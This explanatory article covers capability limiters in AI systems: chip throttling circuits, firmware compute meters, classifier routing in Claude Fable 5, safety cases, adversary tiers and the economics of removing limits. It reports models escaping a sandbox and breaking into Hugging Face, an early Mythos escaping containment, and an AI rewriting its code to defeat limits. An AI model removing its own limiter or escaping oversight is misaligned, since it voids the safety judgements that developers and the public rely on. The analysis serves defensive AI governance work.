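# Preventing the removal of capability limits from AI systems

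## What a limiter is and where it sits in an AI system

A limiter is any part of an AI system meant to keep the system's capability below what the rest of the system could deliver. Capability covers both what a system can do and how fast. A limiter may be a circuit on a chip, a rule in the software that starts the chip, a filter in front of a model, or a property of the model itself. Some limiters act all the time, like the governor that caps a lorry's speed well below what its engine could reach. Others act only when a particular request or an outside command triggers them.

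Developers and governments use limiters when they want to give more people access to a powerful system than they would trust with all of its capabilities. A limiter made it possible for the AI company Anthropic to release its model Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 would have the same hacking ability as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April not to release generally, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

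### Training and inference

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training creates or changes these weights. A program repeatedly feeds data through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes a training run as a workload, often spread over many chips, that uses large quantities of data to teach a model some task.

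During inference, chips use a finished model's fixed weights to turn a request into an answer. A limit on inference restricts how much anyone can use an existing model, while a limit on training restricts making new models and altering old ones, including alterations that would remove a limit from the weights.

### Four layers, with a limiter in each

The lowest layer of an AI system is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) used in data centres. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) presents circuits for this layer that shrink or slow a GPU's on-chip memory on command, which slows the model running on it.

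*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a limiter in a chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and governs the chip. The limiter is a meter that counts the chip's clock cycles and halts the chip when it has used up a permitted number. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about eight days of work on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU that runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second. Petrie expected such a meter to be simpler to build than the restriction on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because a meter does not have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

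The operating software runs above the firmware. It consists of the operating system and the programs that load a model and pass users' requests to it. Fable 5's main limiter sits at this level. Classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject, look for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or "distillation" (using one model's answers to train another). When they find one, the system sends the request to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (Toohey, 2026) reported that Anthropic put the share of sessions affected at under 5%. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which monitors watch for suspicious activity and move high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity.

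The top layer is the weights, and a limit can be trained into them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it disclosed that during training it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" (quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*) the model's cyber capabilities. The aim was to lower that ability without affecting others. This kind of limit is copied along with the weights, with no separate filter to switch off, though further training can change the weights again. Anthropic also shipped Opus 4.7 with filters that detect and block prohibited requests.

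The layers differ greatly in maturity. By 2026, limiters in operating software were in daily commercial use, and at least one developer had tried them in the weights. Limiters on the chip are mostly still designs. Ma and Forzani tested their circuits in a simulator, and they describe most other proposals for hardware enforcement as policy ideas that engineers could not yet build from.

### Locked and omitted functions

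Suppose two new cars both have cold seats. One has heating elements under the upholstery, but the car's software keeps them off until the owner pays a fee. The other has no heating elements. Heating is a locked function in the first car because the parts are present but disabled, and removing the lock makes them work. It is an omitted function in the second car, where there is no lock to remove and an owner who wants warm seats has to buy and fit the parts.

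Apple's iPhone is another example of locking. CNAS notes that mechanisms on the phone's chip prevent anyone from installing unauthorised applications. The processor could run these applications if the mechanisms didn't block them.

Fable 5's hacking ability is locked in the same sense. Ma and Forzani point out that filters and safety training constrain a model's output but leave its underlying capability intact, so the limit is only as strong as those filters and that training. An accelerator made without the parts that large-scale training needs would be a case of omission. Weights are harder to classify. A model may fail a hacking test because it never learned the skill or because training taught it not to show it. The two cases can look alike from outside, but a suppressed skill is likely to be much easier to bring back than a missing one is to teach.

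Omitting a function is probably safer than locking it when the function has no legitimate use, but omission denies the function to everyone. Ma and Forzani make this complaint about export rules that cap a chip's total performance. The cap keeps powerful hardware from unauthorised buyers, but a chip built to comply with it cannot run the most advanced models for anyone. A lock can allow access for a hospital or a security team while keeping others out, which justifies the extra work of protecting it.

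### Limiters and kill switches

A limiter reduces an AI system's capability but leaves it running, whereas a kill switch stops it. Press coverage often confuses the two. For example, Toohey's headline calls Fable 5's fallback a kill switch, although the user still gets an answer from a weaker model.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), also by Petrie, describes an actual kill switch for AI chips. The design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. According to the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), each one controls a piece of logic that the chip needs to work, and disables that logic without valid authorisation. Ma and Forzani object that shutting down a whole chip also stops harmless work running on it. They think a shutdown suits a threat that is certain and severe, while a limiter allows a proportionate response when the threat's severity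 is uncertain.

Some mechanisms are both limiters and off-switches. Petrie's firmware meter limits how much work a chip can do while the regulator keeps issuing new licences, and shuts the chip off once the regulator stops.

### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

Most locks on chips and firmware depend on checking a file. Before a device accepts new firmware or a new licence, it must verify that the file comes from someone entitled to issue it and that nobody has altered it on the way.

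The check begins with a hash, a fixed-length number that a hash function computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 binary digits. A hash from a good function works as a fingerprint for the file, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

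A public-key signature ties that fingerprint to a person or organization. The signer makes signatures with a private key, which stays secret. Anyone may have the mathematically matched public key, which can check signatures but not make them. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash and transforms the hash with the private key. The result is the signature, which accompanies the file. The receiving device applies the public key to the signature to recover the signer's hash, then compares it with the hash it computes from the file it received.

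Very small numbers are enough to show the arithmetic of RSA, one common signature scheme. Say that a regulator wants to license chip number 12 for 25 cycles:

- **Hash.** The toy hash function adds the two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The sum is 37, so the hash is 4.
- **Sign.** The private key is 7. The regulator raises the hash to the 7th power, 4⁷ = 16,384, and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. The signature is 16.
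- **Check.** The public key is 3 (together with the number 33). The chip computes 16³ = 4,096, whose remainder after division by 33 is 4. This matches the hash of the licence, and the chip accepts it.
- **Check an altered licence.** The owner changes 25 cycles to 90. The sum is now 102 and the hash is 3. The signature still yields 4, and the chip rejects the licence.

The toy example also shows why real systems need a stronger hash and a larger key. If the owner had written 58 cycles instead of 90, the sum would have been 70 and the hash 4 again, and the chip would have accepted the forgery. Real hash functions are designed to make such matches practically impossible to find. The key is also weak, because anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key from the public one. The corresponding number in a typical RSA key has more than 600 digits.

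A signature check is only as reliable as the public key it uses and the program that runs it. In Petrie's design the regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, so the chip must first verify the firmware by checking the chip maker's signature. Earlier code has to run that check, and that code must be verified too. This chain ends at the root of trust, the small, unchangeable part of a chip on which every later security check depends. On Nvidia's H100, a dedicated security component authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start from it, according to the product documentation that Petrie quotes. These checks don't help if a private key leaks, because anyone with the regulator's key can write licences that every chip will accept, and anyone with the chip maker's key can do the same with firmware.

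### Where the idea came from

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called deliberately limiting an AI's abilities "stunting". He divided the ways people could control an AI far more intelligent than themselves into motivation selection, which shapes the AI's goals, and capability control, which restricts what it can do. Stunting is a form of capability control, as are "boxing" (cutting the AI off from the outside world), incentives for cooperation, and tripwires that shut a project down when a test detects danger. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists slow hardware, reduced memory and restricted data as means of stunting.

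Bostrom was doubtful about stunting AI systems. Too much stunting would leave only unintelligent software, while an AI stunted too little might overcome its limits. Restricting data might also fail, because a sufficiently intelligent system could infer a great deal from a narrow set of facts about, say, peptide chemistry. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, adds that stunting may help only temporarily, since a careful developer's limited AI could fall behind a careless developer's unlimited one. But a limited AI might still be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation, according to the same notes.

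Fable 5 is a fair test of the first dilemma, though it is far less powerful than the system Bostrom had in mind. Understanding AI found that just after its release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. Anthropic had accepted such errors because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a different model, Opus 5. Limiting one subject at a time eases the dilemma but does not remove it, because researchers in drug development still could not use Fable 5 for some of their work.

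In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) tried to quantify stunting, using the human brain as a reference. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They estimated the brain's storage at no more than 10¹⁵ bits and recommended giving an AGI far less. They considered anything above 10 Gb unsafe, since it would leave room for roughly the whole text of the English Wikipedia. They wanted a working memory that could point to only two or three stored items at once, and delays that grew with the complexity of a decision. They also proposed copying human biases, such as the planning fallacy, so that an AGI would be bad at planning a takeover.

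The storage figure is now outdated. Llama 3 70B, an openly downloadable model of modest size by 2026 standards, has 70 billion weights, which fill about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's caveats have held up better. They warned that hardware limits alone are not enough, because an AI held to human speed might still think better than any human, or might buy more computing power online. Counting operations per second has a similar weakness, since the brain may use its operations inefficiently and an AGI might do more with fewer. They also conceded that general intelligence might be impossible under constraints as heavy as the ones they proposed.

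Detailed proposals for limits on the chip itself date from 2024 and grew out of concern about the smuggling of AI chips past American export controls. In January, CNAS introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" and sketched a security module that would block any chip that lacked valid firmware or, where required, a current licence. Petrie's firmware design followed in April. In August, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed additions to accelerators that could support international agreements on AI. The CNAS design and Petrie's April design were meant to enforce export controls, so the adversary was a person or a state with a chip they should not have. Ma and Forzani's 2026 design also counts the model itself as a possible attacker, as Bostrom had, and so puts the controls where no software can reach them.

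## Why removing a limiter is treated as a safety problem

When a system with a limiter passes a safety review, the verdict applies to the system and the limiter together. The argument for treating removal as a safety problem follows from this in three steps:

1. Evaluators judged the system safe enough for some use, and they judged it with the limiter on.
2. The limiter holds a capability back without destroying it, so the same system can do more once the limiter is gone.
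3. The judgement therefore applies only while the limiter stays in place, and anyone who relies on it needs a reason to think that removal is unlikely.

The argument does not settle whether a system is dangerous without its limiter, and often nobody knows. Claude Fable 5 is a clearer case than most, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos, a model equally capable at hacking, from the general public.

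Removing a limiter cannot restore a function that developers left out of the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out the usual order of preference in safety engineering for developers of advanced AI. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they cannot, they reduce its likelihood or severity, and someone responsible for the system decides whether to accept the residual risk. Omitting a function eliminates the hazard, while locking it leaves a residual risk that someone will remove the lock.

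The acceptable chance of a lock being removed depends on what the lock prevents. Risk in this field means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a lock on help with biological weapons has to be much stronger than a cap on a chip's speed. British safety regulation asks for risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop when the burden of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe looks infinite, so even a negligible chance would seem too high. They propose the British principle as a way to handle this problem, though someone still has to decide what counts as grossly disproportionate.

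### What a test of the limited system leaves out

A test with the limiter on cannot show whether a model lacks a skill or the limiter is suppressing it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers test a model both before and after adding safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. The researchers found that leading companies rarely tested both versions and often reported results too vaguely to guide policy.

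Evaluators cannot try every possible input, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) explains. Testing with prompts also leaves the model unmodified. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for modified models, starts from the concern that evaluators often examine only the original model and so get an unrealistically favourable picture of its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of a model anyone can download has to include malicious modification. It adds that nobody yet has a rigorous way to estimate how badly a model could behave after realistic tampering.

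Evaluators have to turn a limiter off to find out what it holds back, and doing so can itself be dangerous. Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* (July 2026) that OpenAI had lowered the guardrails on several models to measure their hacking ability. The models got out of their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since moved to training its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A test without the limiter needs containment that doesn't depend on the limiter.

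### The jump in capability

A developer who trains a stronger model can normally test it before release. Removing a limiter skips that step. The system immediately gains all the capabilities the limiter held back, possibly without the developer's knowledge, and people who planned their defences around the limited system get no warning.

For limits on speed, the jump in performance after removal is easy to calculate. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, the strongest settings cut a GPU's performance on some AI workloads by about 80%, so removing such a limit would make the chip about five times as fast on those workloads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a harsher scheme, from a report by the research organisation RAND, in which a GPU without a current licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Unlocking that chip would make it 100 times as fast.

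Faster hardware does not make a given model more intelligent. Ma and Forzani reason that an AI on slowed hardware must either take longer to do the same work or switch to a weaker model to maintain its speed. Unlocking the hardware lets a user get the same answers sooner or use a stronger model at the same speed as before. Removing a limit on skill, by contrast, can restore an ability that the limited system did not offer at all.

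### Inability claims and control claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and OpenAI was among the AI developers using them by November 2026. Anyone writing a safety case for a limited system has to specify what kind of safety they are claiming.

*Safety Cases* (2024) explains the ways to argue that an AI system is safe by asking how one might show that a robber will not steal a diamond. One could argue that the robber is an infant who could not steal it under any circumstances, which is an inability argument, or that the robber is in jail, which is a control argument. Relying on a limiter is a control argument, because the limiter restrains the system as jail restrains the robber.

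Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give each argument a standard wording. Their version of the inability claim is that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". Their control claim concedes that the system could cause serious harm, and rests on three sub-claims about restriction, modification and theft. Related work on safety cases supplies two more. Applied to a limiter, the full set is:

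1. With the limiter on, the system cannot cause the harm in question.
2. Nobody will modify the limiter, or the system around it, so that the harmful capability becomes usable.
3. Nobody will steal the weights and run them where the limiter does not apply.
4. The limiter is on at all times. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) identifies this as an assumption behind every control argument.
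5. The developer has said how long the claim lasts and what observation would cancel it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) asks for both.

All five must hold at once. For example, if each were 95% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five holding would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. They also need to be rechecked after every change. Lee and colleagues warn that retraining, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and access to new tools can invalidate earlier evidence, and that many products run on a model that another company updates without notice.

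An inability claim would avoid most of this work, because a thief or hostile owner would gain nothing dangerous, but it is much harder to support. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months and reported several problems in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around it. They also noted that some of the skills the model supposedly lacked make a product more useful, so the developer would be working to add them.

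The reviewers' most damaging point was that an AI could cause harm without the stealth of a top human expert, which Google DeepMind had assumed it would need. They cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a bad software release in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither involved stealth. A claim that an AI is unable to cause harm can therefore fail even when the tests are accurate, if the evaluators tested for the wrong ability.

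*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks Google DeepMind's argument to rely mainly on control measures. It finds a strong case for dropping the inability part of the argument entirely. It leaves open whether tools, memory and accumulated context could give a deployed system an ability the tested model lacked.

Developers can argue either that a system is unable to cause harm or that controls prevent it from doing so. The first argument would hold even if the limiter were removed, but the evidence for it is rarely good enough. The second is easier to support at the time of a review, but the controls have to keep working afterward.

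People can undo refusal training in models they have downloaded, so a model that refuses because of its training may not stay safe once it is modified. Lee and colleagues class this kind of refusal as an intrinsic limit, and refusal that comes from an external filter as a control. That seems too generous, because it comes close to treating a limit trained into the weights as inability. A better standard is whether the ability stays missing after determined attempts to restore it, which several researchers cited in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) have proposed as evidence of true inability.

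### One copy and many chips

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each hold a copy of the same limited model, and that each independently has a 0.1% chance of removing the limiter. The chance that none of them removes it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

A model's limiter has to be removed only once, because the weights are a file and every copy of the unlocked version is also unlocked. Whoever removes the limiter can pass that version on. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes how someone who stole a model could strip out its safeguards and distribute the unconstrained version at scale.

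Now suppose that the 1,000 organisations each hold one limited chip and have the same chance of unlocking it. Again there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, but each success unlocks only that organisation's chip, and the others still have to unlock their own. On average, one chip is unlocked, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million.

How much a single unlocked chip matters depends on its use. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. A limit on training can therefore still work when some chips are unlocked, but a limit on inference can tolerate far fewer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar distinction between stealing data, which might require breaking into one device, and escaping a licensing scheme, which might require modifying thousands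 or millions. Petrie's design for embedded off-switches, for instance, is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

The example's weakest assumption is that each chip is unlocked independently. Chips of the same model share a design and usually share firmware, so a single flaw could affect all of them. In the extreme case, one flaw is the only way to unlock any of the 1,000 chips, and there is a 0.1% chance that anyone finds it. The chance that at least one chip is unlocked then falls from 63% to 0.1%, but if someone does find the flaw, all 1,000 are unlocked. The average number of unlocked chips is still one, but for someone who needs 1,000 chips, the chance of getting them rises from practically zero to one in a thousand.

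*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that a state that found a flaw in the controlling logic might be able to exploit it across its whole fleet. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that if one state did this secretly, it could become the only party not bound by an agreement, and other states might take drastic steps to stop it.

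A developer can lower the risk that someone removes a model's limits by reducing the number of holders of the model or each holder's chance of success. Running the model on its own servers and giving customers only the answers cuts the number of holders to one. With 1,000 holders, each holder's chance must be about 1 in 100,000 to keep the overall chance below 1%. If the first barrier leaves each holder a 1 in 1,000 chance, a second that stops 99 out of 100 of those who get past it would achieve this. OpenAI similarly says it layers its protections so that it does not depend on any single one. The calculation works only if the barriers fail independently, and two filters built on the same model may well share a weakness.

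### Who might remove a limiter

The owner of a chip or a downloaded model has the most opportunity to remove its limits, because they have unlimited time and don't need to break in. Most owners will never try. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, will probably lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, but a few highly motivated users are a concern.

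A thief who takes a model's weights can run the model without any filter that runs on the developer's servers. An insider may not have to defeat the limiter, since some employees' jobs require the power to change it or switch it off. A state can work in secret or in the open. One that had decided to break a treaty openly might assign thousands of experts to the task, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

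The AI system itself may also remove its limiter. Ma and Forzani plan for a model that can run code, rewrite its own low-level programs and interact with the operating system. They also allow for a human attacker with physical access to the chip, but they assume that neither can alter the chip's circuits. That assumption is reasonable for software but harder to justify for a well-equipped person, so their design needs separate physical protection.

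After the Hugging Face incident, an AI removing a limiter is more than a theoretical possibility. The models went beyond the environment OpenAI meant them to work in. The example is imperfect because a sandbox contains a system without reducing its capability, and because OpenAI had told the models to attempt advanced attacks. Metz recounts a similar episode at Anthropic, in which a researcher urged an early version of Mythos to escape a sandbox and send a message. The model did both, then gained broad internet access.

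Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides the human adversaries of a hardware limit into three tiers, each of which implies a different standard of protection.

| Adversary | What they could realistically do | What protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actors | Exploit weak firmware or licence checks to avoid fees or reporting duties | Make removal cost more than compliance, mainly with signed firmware and checks at start-up |
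| Well-resourced non-state groups | Attack selected chips physically, with equipment that is on sale | Make removal cost more than compliance even for someone who has the chip in hand |
| Nation-states | Defeat individual chips in specialist laboratories, or compromise a whole production run | Leave evidence that inspectors can find later |

High-end accelerators already have some of the protection that the commercial tier calls for. But their designers built these features for cloud computing, where customers share hardware they cannot physically access, and the RAND report found that the features do not protect a GPU from physical attack. Designs meant to resist non-state groups are less mature. Ansari doubts that Petrie's security blocks, at about 40,000 transistors each, leave enough room for defences against physical attack.

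Ansari argues that chip protections don't have to be unbreakable, even against nation-states, because altering thousands of chips one at a time would be uneconomic for a state too. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has broken its commitments. Limits on chips can rely partly on detection because inspectors who find an altered chip can still have it taken out of use. A limit on a model has to prevent removal, because evidence of theft comes too late once someone has copied the weights. Barnett argues that even an honest government might be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy.

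### Objections to relying on limiters

One objection is that limiters create false assurance. Ansari warns that hardware controls designed without attention to adversaries could give a false sense of security and delay better alternatives. Safety engineers use a related term, "paper safety", for a safety case that merely approves a decision someone has already made. A weak limiter helps a little if the developer would have released the full system anyway, but it can do harm if the developer would otherwise have kept the system private, because the limiter is then the reason outsiders can reach it at all. Fable 5 seems to be the second case, given Anthropic's earlier decision on Mythos. The objection is compatible with the argument from removability, since it describes what happens when people accept a judgement about the limited system and forget the condition attached to it.

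A more radical objection is that a limiter leaves unused capability in place that someone could later release. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause a catastrophe, even if it is harmless today. On this view, a limiter cannot make such a system acceptable, and governments should prevent anyone from training it. Limited chips also hold unused capability. If 100,000 accelerators are held at 1% of their speed, they do the work of 1,000, but a single shared flaw could restore them all to full speed.

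The objection is that the capability still exists and nobody can keep removal unlikely for long enough. It is persuasive for model weights and catastrophic harms, since one failure is enough and nobody can reverse it. It is weaker for lesser harms, where leaving a function out would deny it to everyone to prevent damage that society could absorb. Its scope is also a problem, because almost any large model could learn something dangerous with enough retraining. A workable test is whether restoring the capability would take far fewer resources than building it from nothing. Many locked models would fail this test, because fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the computing used in the original training, according to research that Ansari cites.

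However, a limiter may not have to last forever. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models only several months behind the best private ones. Once anyone can download an equally capable model that has no limiter, removing the limiter from the older model adds little danger.

Owners also have legitimate reasons to modify what they bought, such as repairing a chip, keeping it working after the company that issues its licences has closed, looking for security flaws, or adapting a model to their language or trade. Even when the motive is good, the original safety judgement no longer applies, because a hospital that disables a filter to get answers about virology has the same unlocked model that a criminal would have. The hospital can lower the risk by controlling who uses the model, but the original evaluators did not assess that arrangement.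 Some owners may even weaken a limit by accident. *TamperBench* notes that harmless fine-tuning can destabilise a model's safeguards. Legitimate demand makes removal more likely, which is a reason to offer owners an approved way to lift a limit, although whoever controls that process could abuse it.

Some limits protect commercial interests rather than people. Intel On Demand charges customers to enable features already present in their processors. A customer who bypassed the lock would cost Intel money, but no safety judgement depends on it, so the argument from removability does not apply. Other limits serve both purposes. Fable 5's block on distillation protects Anthropic from competitors who would copy its model, and it may also stop someone from producing a similar model without the filters. Ansari warns that central control of computing power could let established AI companies capture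 their regulators and suppress academic and open-source research. A company that describes a limit as a safety measure should therefore be able to name the safety judgement that depends on it.

Using the same lock for paid features and dangerous ones also makes it less safe, because ordinary customers then have a reason to break it, and a method someone develops to save money will also unlock the dangerous features. In the example of 1,000 holders, raising each holder's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 63% to 95%.

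## Choosing what to limit

A designer can limit AI hardware in four main ways: slowing each chip, capping its total computation, restricting the links between chips, or making chips that cannot train models. The best choice depends on the harm the limit should prevent. Restricting links across a data centre would barely slow someone who already has a dangerous model, since running it takes only a few chips. But any of the four limits could interfere with training a new model.

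| Limit on | What removal restores | How to get round it without removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Running speed | The chip's full speed, immediately | Use more limited chips, wait longer or run a smaller model |
| Total computation | Work beyond the ceiling, at the same speed as before | Split the work into smaller runs or use more efficient algorithms |
| Links between chips | The ability to combine many chips into one training cluster | Use training methods that exchange less data |
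| Ability to train | Training, if the designer locked it; nothing, if the designer omitted it | Train on other chips |

### Slowing the chip

Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton describe their throttling circuits as the first concrete design for slowing an AI chip while it runs. The circuits restrict the memory that feeds the chip's arithmetic units, which have to wait when they have no data. The researchers left the units themselves unchanged because they judged that changing them would cost more and do more harm to other programs.

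The tests used a simulated Nvidia A100, run on a program that models a GPU cycle by cycle. They covered ten controls, each of which either cut a resource to as little as one-eighth of normal or lengthened a delay up to eightfold. The workloads were the large matrix multiplications that take up most of a language model's running time, in sizes taken from DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B.

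Of the four controls that did best, three act on the L2 cache, fast memory that all the chip's cores use, and one acts on shared memory, a smaller store inside each core. The last column gives the number of flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

| Control at its strongest setting | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Flip-flops added |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
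| L2 delay raised eightfold | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 replies cut to one-eighth of their normal rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access cut to one-eighth | 63% | 17% | 0 |

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, and in decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the prefill test, the chip used each weight for 4,096 tokens, so it gained a lot from keeping data in the cache. With a smaller cache, it had to repeatedly fetch the same data from slower memory outside the processor. Longer delays made little difference, because the chip had plenty of other calculations to do while it waited.

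In decode, the chip handled 128 requests together and produced one token for each, so it used each weight for only 128 tokens. It had little data worth keeping in the cache, so a smaller cache hardly mattered. But it also had little other work to do while it waited, so every added delay had its full effect.

A limiter therefore needs at least two of these controls. A chip with only the cache control would still write answers at 97% of full speed. In tests, the delay control worked best on small batches and the other three on large ones, with the changeover between about 512 and 1,024 tokens processed together. Most pairs of controls slowed the chip less than their separate effects would suggest, because both restricted the same flow of data. A few pairs slowed it more. For example, a smaller cache sends more requests to the outside memory, so slowing that memory as well has a larger effect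 on prefill.

The strongest single control was slowing the clock of the chip's internal network, which cut prefill speed by 87%. The researchers did not include it among the four because it affects nearly everything on the chip.

Each control switches in one cycle, but the chip takes longer to settle at its new speed. In prefill, settling took about 5,000 cycles for shared memory and 5,000 to 7,000 for L2 replies. It took about 80,000 for cache size, because old data stays in the cache until new data replaces it. At 1.41 billion cycles a second, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds, though the study gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error. The researchers could not measure settling in the same way for decode, where most of the delay builds up at the end of a calculation.

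They also ran six other programs, covering scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The memory controls slowed these far less than they slowed the language models, except for one physics simulation that also relies on shared memory. Switching off cores slowed almost everything. The result for the memory controls is encouraging for a data centre that runs mixed work, although six programs on default settings are a small test.

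The study did not test training. Its figures for complete models add up the times of five main operations and leave out smaller ones. The researchers expect the same trends on newer GPUs but measured only the A100 design.

The scheme depends on Ma and Forzani's assumption that nobody can alter the chip's circuits. The throttle should hold against software, and they argue that even an AI that rewrote its own code would recover little speed. But all the memory is still on the chip, so full speed is a locked function, and anyone who could disable the throttle would get full speed back.

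The throttle also does nothing until something triggers it. Ma and Forzani leave the detection of dangerous behaviour to others. They suggest that a trusted authority could send a signed command to trigger the throttle, but accept that an attacker might try to block it. If the command never arrives, the chip keeps running at full speed. A designer could instead make the throttle a form of licence, keeping the chip slow until it receives permission.

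### When removal pays

Someone with a slowed chip can get more speed by removing the limiter or by buying more slowed chips. The calculation below compares the two using illustrative prices. It does not come from any of the works cited here.

Suppose that a limiter leaves a fraction *f* of full speed, that a chip costs *C*, and that removing the limiter costs *R* per chip. Matching one full-speed chip takes 1/*f* slowed chips. The owner already has one, so they need 1/*f* − 1 more. Removal is cheaper when

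*R* < *C*(1/*f* − 1)

If a limiter cuts a chip's speed by 80%, *f* = 0.2, and the owner would need four more chips to make up the lost speed. At $30,000 per chip, those would cost $120,000, so removing the limiter is worthwhile if it costs less than that. The threshold is $30,000 for a limiter that halves the chip's speed and $2.97 million for one that leaves only 1% of full speed, as in the RAND scheme for unlicensed chips. The more a limiter slows a chip, the more an owner can justify spending to remove it, and the stronger its protection has to be.

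The right value of *f* depends on the workload. For an owner who mostly runs decode, the cache control alone gives *f* = 0.97, and removing it would be worth less than $1,000.

The cost of removal per chip also depends on how many chips the owner has. If developing a method costs $50 million and applying it costs $5,000 a chip, removal costs $505,000 a chip for an owner with 100 chips, who would do better to buy more slowed chips. For an owner with 1,000 chips, it costs $55,000 a chip, which is below the $120,000 threshold. Removal becomes the cheaper option at 435 chips. This is a reason to vary the protection between batches of chips, so that an attacker cannot spread the development cost over all of them.

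The formula leaves out the electricity, space and networking that extra chips need, which make removal more attractive. Electricity alone matters little at these prices, since running four extra chips that draw 700 watts each would cost about $2,000 a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Fines, the risk of ruining a chip and the loss of the maker's support make removal less attractive.

The formula also assumes that the owner can buy more chips. A smuggler or a state under export controls may be unable to, and would instead compare the cost of removal with the black-market price or with going without more chips. Removing the limit could then be worthwhile for them even at a cost far above $120,000.

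### Capping total computation

A cap on total computation lets a chip run at full speed until it has done a set amount of work. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling for training runs.

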